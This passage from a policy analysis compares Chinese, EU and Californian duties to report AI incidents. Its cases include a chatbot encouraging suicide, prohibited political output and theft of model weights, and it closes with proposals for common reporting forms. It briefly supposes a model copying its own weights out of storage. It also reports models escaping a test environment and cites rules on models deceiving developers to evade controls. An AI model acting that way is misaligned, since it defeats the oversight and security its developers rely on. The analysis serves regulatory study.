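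Under the Chinese rules, once a user clearly states that he intends to kill himself, the provider must intervene and contact his guardian or emergency contact. Encouraging him breaks the companion rules, and the encouragement is probably also illegal content, which the provider must report to the authorities. These duties apply even if he survives. The report has no deadline in hours, and the companion rules do not require the provider to tell officials that its service is dangerous. The fine is at most 200,000 yuan, though the authorities can also close the service.

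EU law has no comparable duty to contact his family. Its reporting duty starts only after serious harm, but it is more specific than China's. The developer must report within ten days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. If a journalist sends it the conversations on 1 February, the report is due by 11 February, even if the man died the previous autumn. Under the Code, the first report describes the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the company's response. The final report also analyses the root cause, including what the user and the model wrote. Chinese rules do not require any of these details in a report on illegal content.

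The developer also has to look for such cases. The Code's signatories review police and media reports and tell users and companies that build on their models how to report an incident. A developer that hid the death could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The EU's advantage shrinks if a start-up builds the companion app on another company's model, because only the model's developer has to report, and it may never learn of the death. If the model is a small one without systemic risk, the rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to report. In China the start-up would have the same duties whichever model it used.

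### Prohibited political answers shown to 12,000 users

The fourth failure is the faulty update that made a chatbot answer questions about a border region with separatist slogans, described in the section on deadlines. In China the company must report this as illegal content, but the four-hour limit for cybersecurity incidents probably applies only if a hacker caused the slogans. The penalty could range from a correction order to suspension of the service.

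The company would have nothing to report in the EU, where calling for a region's independence is generally lawful. The difference goes beyond which opinions each government tolerates, since the AI Act doesn't require companies to report a text merely because it is illegal. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, but a chatbot that produced it for 12,000 Germans might not cause any of the four kinds of serious harm in the Act, though a lawyer could argue that it falls under the fundamental rights category.

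China's rules are stricter here. It is unclear whether that protects users, since the duty applies to a slogan that a user requested as a joke as well as to one that might start a riot.

### Theft of a leading model's weights

In the last case an intruder copies the weights of the company's best model, and no user notices anything.

The Code gives the developer five days to report this to the AI Office. The requirement applies whether an outsider steals the weights or the model itself copies them out of secure storage, even if nobody is physically harmed. This goes somewhat beyond the Act, which does not list stolen weights among its four kinds of harm. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report the theft unless it seriously harms property.

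California's rule for the most advanced models is narrower. It counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

In China the theft clearly counts as a cybersecurity incident, and if it is serious enough, the company has four hours to report it. One threshold is a direct economic loss of 5 million yuan. A leading model costs far more than that to train, but the company still has its own copy, so its real loss is the business it may lose to whoever has the stolen one. Officials might not consider that a direct loss. Theft of important data is another possible ground, at least in the December 2023 draft of the grading annex, but it is unclear whether model weights qualify. Given what is at stake, the authorities would probably expect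 a report. The company would also have to inform the police.

Zhang Ying, in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), notes that the EU duty may not cover unreleased models. This gap matters for theft, because a thief would probably prefer the newest model, which is the most likely to be unreleased. The Chinese cyber incident measures don't have this gap, because they protect the company's network even if the model is unreleased.

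### The results side by side

In the table, "uncertain" means the rules do not settle the answer. The EU penalties are for failing to report, while the Chinese penalties can also be for the output or the security failure.

| Failure | Place | Must anyone report? | From whom to whom | Deadline | Who else must hear? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | China | Uncertain, probably yes | Provider to the cyberspace administration | "Promptly" | A user who complains | Uncertain, probably a warning or correction order |
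| Insult | EU | No | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
| False accusation | China | Yes | Provider to the "relevant departments" | None in hours | A person who complains | Uncertain, probably a warning or correction order |
| False accusation | EU | Uncertain, probably not for one victim | Developer to the AI Office, if the duty applies | 15 days, if the duty applies | Nobody under the AI Act | 3% of turnover, if the duty applies |
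| Suicide | China | Uncertain, probably yes | Provider to the "relevant departments" | None in hours | Guardian or emergency contact, once the user states the intention | Up to 200,000 yuan, or closure |
| Suicide | EU | Yes, if the model has systemic risk | Developer to the AI Office | 10 days | Nobody | Up to 3% of turnover |
| Political answers | China | Yes | Provider to the "relevant departments", and probably the provincial CAC office after an attack | None in hours, but probably 4 hours after an attack | A user who complains | Uncertain, from a correction order to suspension |
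| Political answers | EU | No | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
| Stolen weights | China | Uncertain, probably yes | Provider to the provincial CAC office and the police | 4 hours to the CAC office | Nobody | Up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases |
| Stolen weights | EU | Yes for signatories of the Code, uncertain for others | Developer to the AI Office | 5 days | Nobody | Up to 3% of turnover |

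### Is China really stricter?

China's rules are stricter about the insult, the accusation and the political answers, at least as written. In the suicide case, they require more while the man is alive, but the EU requires a more detailed report after his death. China's deadline is shorter for the stolen weights, though the EU's rule is clearer.

The results differ because the Chinese duties depend mainly on whether the content was illegal, while the EU reporting duty depends mainly on whether someone suffered serious harm. If the man in the suicide case had survived unharmed because a friend happened to visit, EU rules would no longer require a report. The Chinese duties would stay the same, since the chatbot would have produced the same words.

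The two sets of rules also cover different products. China's rules on illegal content apply to any chatbot offered to the public, however small, while the EU's duties depend on the type of system or the power of the model. An early comparison, *AI incident reporting*, describes the EU duty as covering developers of both high-risk and general-purpose systems. This overstates the EU's reach over ordinary chatbots because, among general-purpose models, the final Act covers only those with systemic risk.

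The EU rules cover some incidents that China's Interim Measures do not. Suppose a factory's internal assistant, which runs on a leading model, gives a worker wrong instructions for a machine, and the worker dies. The Interim Measures do not apply to internal tools, so the company has no duty to report the death under them, though workplace accident rules may require a report. In the EU, the model's developer has ten days to report the incident after learning that its model was involved.

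Chinese and EU rules have both moved a little towards each other. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new EU bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and are closer to the Chinese approach because they concern what a system produces, but they do not add a duty to report each image.

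China also has guidance closer to the EU's focus on risk. ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* contrasts the EU's categories, which depend mostly on intended use, with the five risk levels in China's AI Governance Framework 2.0. The Chinese levels depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. ISACA notes that they broadly match the levels for incident response. If Chinese regulators applied the risk levels to reports on illegal content, a rude remark would no longer trigger the same reporting duty as encouraging suicide.

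### What neither system requires

A model can behave alarmingly without producing illegal text or hurting anyone. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 that models were escaping their test environment, but let the evaluation run. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. If OpenAI had reported the escapes in May, someone outside the company might have asked why the test was still running.

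Neither system clearly required such a report. In the EU, this was because nobody had yet suffered serious harm. In China, the Interim Measures would not have applied to a developer in the same position, because it would have had no public service. It would have had to report a cybersecurity incident only if the escape had done enough damage.

Under the Code, a final incident report can include data on near misses if they seem connected to the incident. The AI Office may therefore receive the warning signs only after the harm has occurred. California's definition goes further by covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the developer must then report it even if nobody has been hurt yet. The exception for tests is sensible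 because researchers routinely provoke bad behaviour, but it would also leave out some of the most useful warnings.

Regulators can ask companies about problems the companies have no duty to report, but only if the regulators already know about them. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and what they changed afterwards. According to Uuk, it also wants information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incident rules don't cover this kind of lawful but worrying development.

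Neither system requires companies to publish incident reports routinely. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to address systemic risks, but they need not publish reports on individual incidents. Outsiders therefore depend on databases such as the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The increase may partly reflect more press coverage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily.

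### How researchers compare the two

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives Chinese companies credit for the rules they must follow. Its July 2025 indicator, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, covers seven companies. It lists the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis rules as reporting frameworks for DeepSeek and Zhipu. For the Western companies, it mostly lists voluntary practices, such as Anthropic's promise to notify the US government if a model needs more than a set level of protection.

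Chinese companies have binding duties, as the indicator states, but these duties are less exact than it suggests. It describes the deadlines as often short, but neither of the two sets of rules it lists has a deadline in hours. Most of the short deadlines are in the cybersecurity rules, which the indicator omits. It also lists the law without evidence that DeepSeek or Zhipu has ever filed a report.

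But another part of the same indicator lists public reports on misuse from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none from DeepSeek or Zhipu. Several of OpenAI's reports describe the accounts it banned and the methods their owners used. These reports are mostly about what users did with the models, so they would not necessarily cover an unprovoked insult from a chatbot. Still, DeepSeek and Zhipu appear to tell the public the least, even though they have the strongest duties to inform the government.

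The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades overall, but cautions that it scores practices, such as self-governance and information-sharing, that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Reviewers for the December edition, the Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), praised safety practices that Chinese law requires, including incident reporting. More recent grades still depend heavily on public documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey for the July 2026 edition, and neither did the non-Chinese companies xAI and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

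### Proposals for common reporting

A common form would make it easier to compare failures across borders. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes one with 29 criteria, under which each country would still decide how to respond under its own laws. The form covers the circumstances of use, how independently the system acted and whether several systems were involved. It also separates direct causes from contributing factors, such as a user relying too much on the system, and records whether groups such as children were affected.

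In the suicide case, such a form would record the man's dependence on the chatbot as well as its last message. It would also fill some gaps in China's cybersecurity incident form, which is designed for hacked servers. The Commission wants reporting on high-risk systems to follow the OECD framework where possible. But Sidhu and colleagues found the Commission's template focuses on identifying the product, for example by serial number and software version, and initially collects less information about causes.

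A shared form would not produce comparable statistics by itself. Even if China and the EU both adopted the OECD's criteria, only Chinese companies would report the political slogans. China and the EU would also have to agree on a small set of events that both want reported, such as deaths and stolen model weights. That seems possible because agreeing on those events doesn't require a shared view of political speech.

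Most countries would first have to fill basic gaps in their rules on reporting serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) checked 105 records on serious incident reporting and found 27 provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting and 78 confirmed gaps. Australia and the United Kingdom each had only two reporting provisions, although both had more than 40 provisions on AI governance overall.

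Sidhu and colleagues recommend standard monitoring and a common reporting template, and they also see a role for people outside the companies. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service faults, but human reports probably matter even more for a private insult, which software may not detect.

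Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studies nine safety-critical industries in the United States and suggests separate systems for learning from failures and for punishing them. A company will volunteer less information if the same report can lead to a fine. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to airport staff. China's duty to report illegal content combines learning and punishment.

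The main objection to broader reporting is the burden. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider duty means more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, prefers to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. The Future Society, a policy group, replies that taking part in a reporting system helps a company show in court that it acted reasonably.

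The Hangzhou ruling on the invented campus partly supports that reply, but error reports could still help later claimants. Barring claimants from using voluntary near-miss reports in court would reduce this risk, though such a bar would be hard to justify for reports of actual harm.

The burden is easier to reduce. The Code lets a company add similar serious incidents to its report on the first one, as long as it meets the original deadline. Under a similar rule in China, a company whose chatbot insulted 100 users a day could send one report and update the count.
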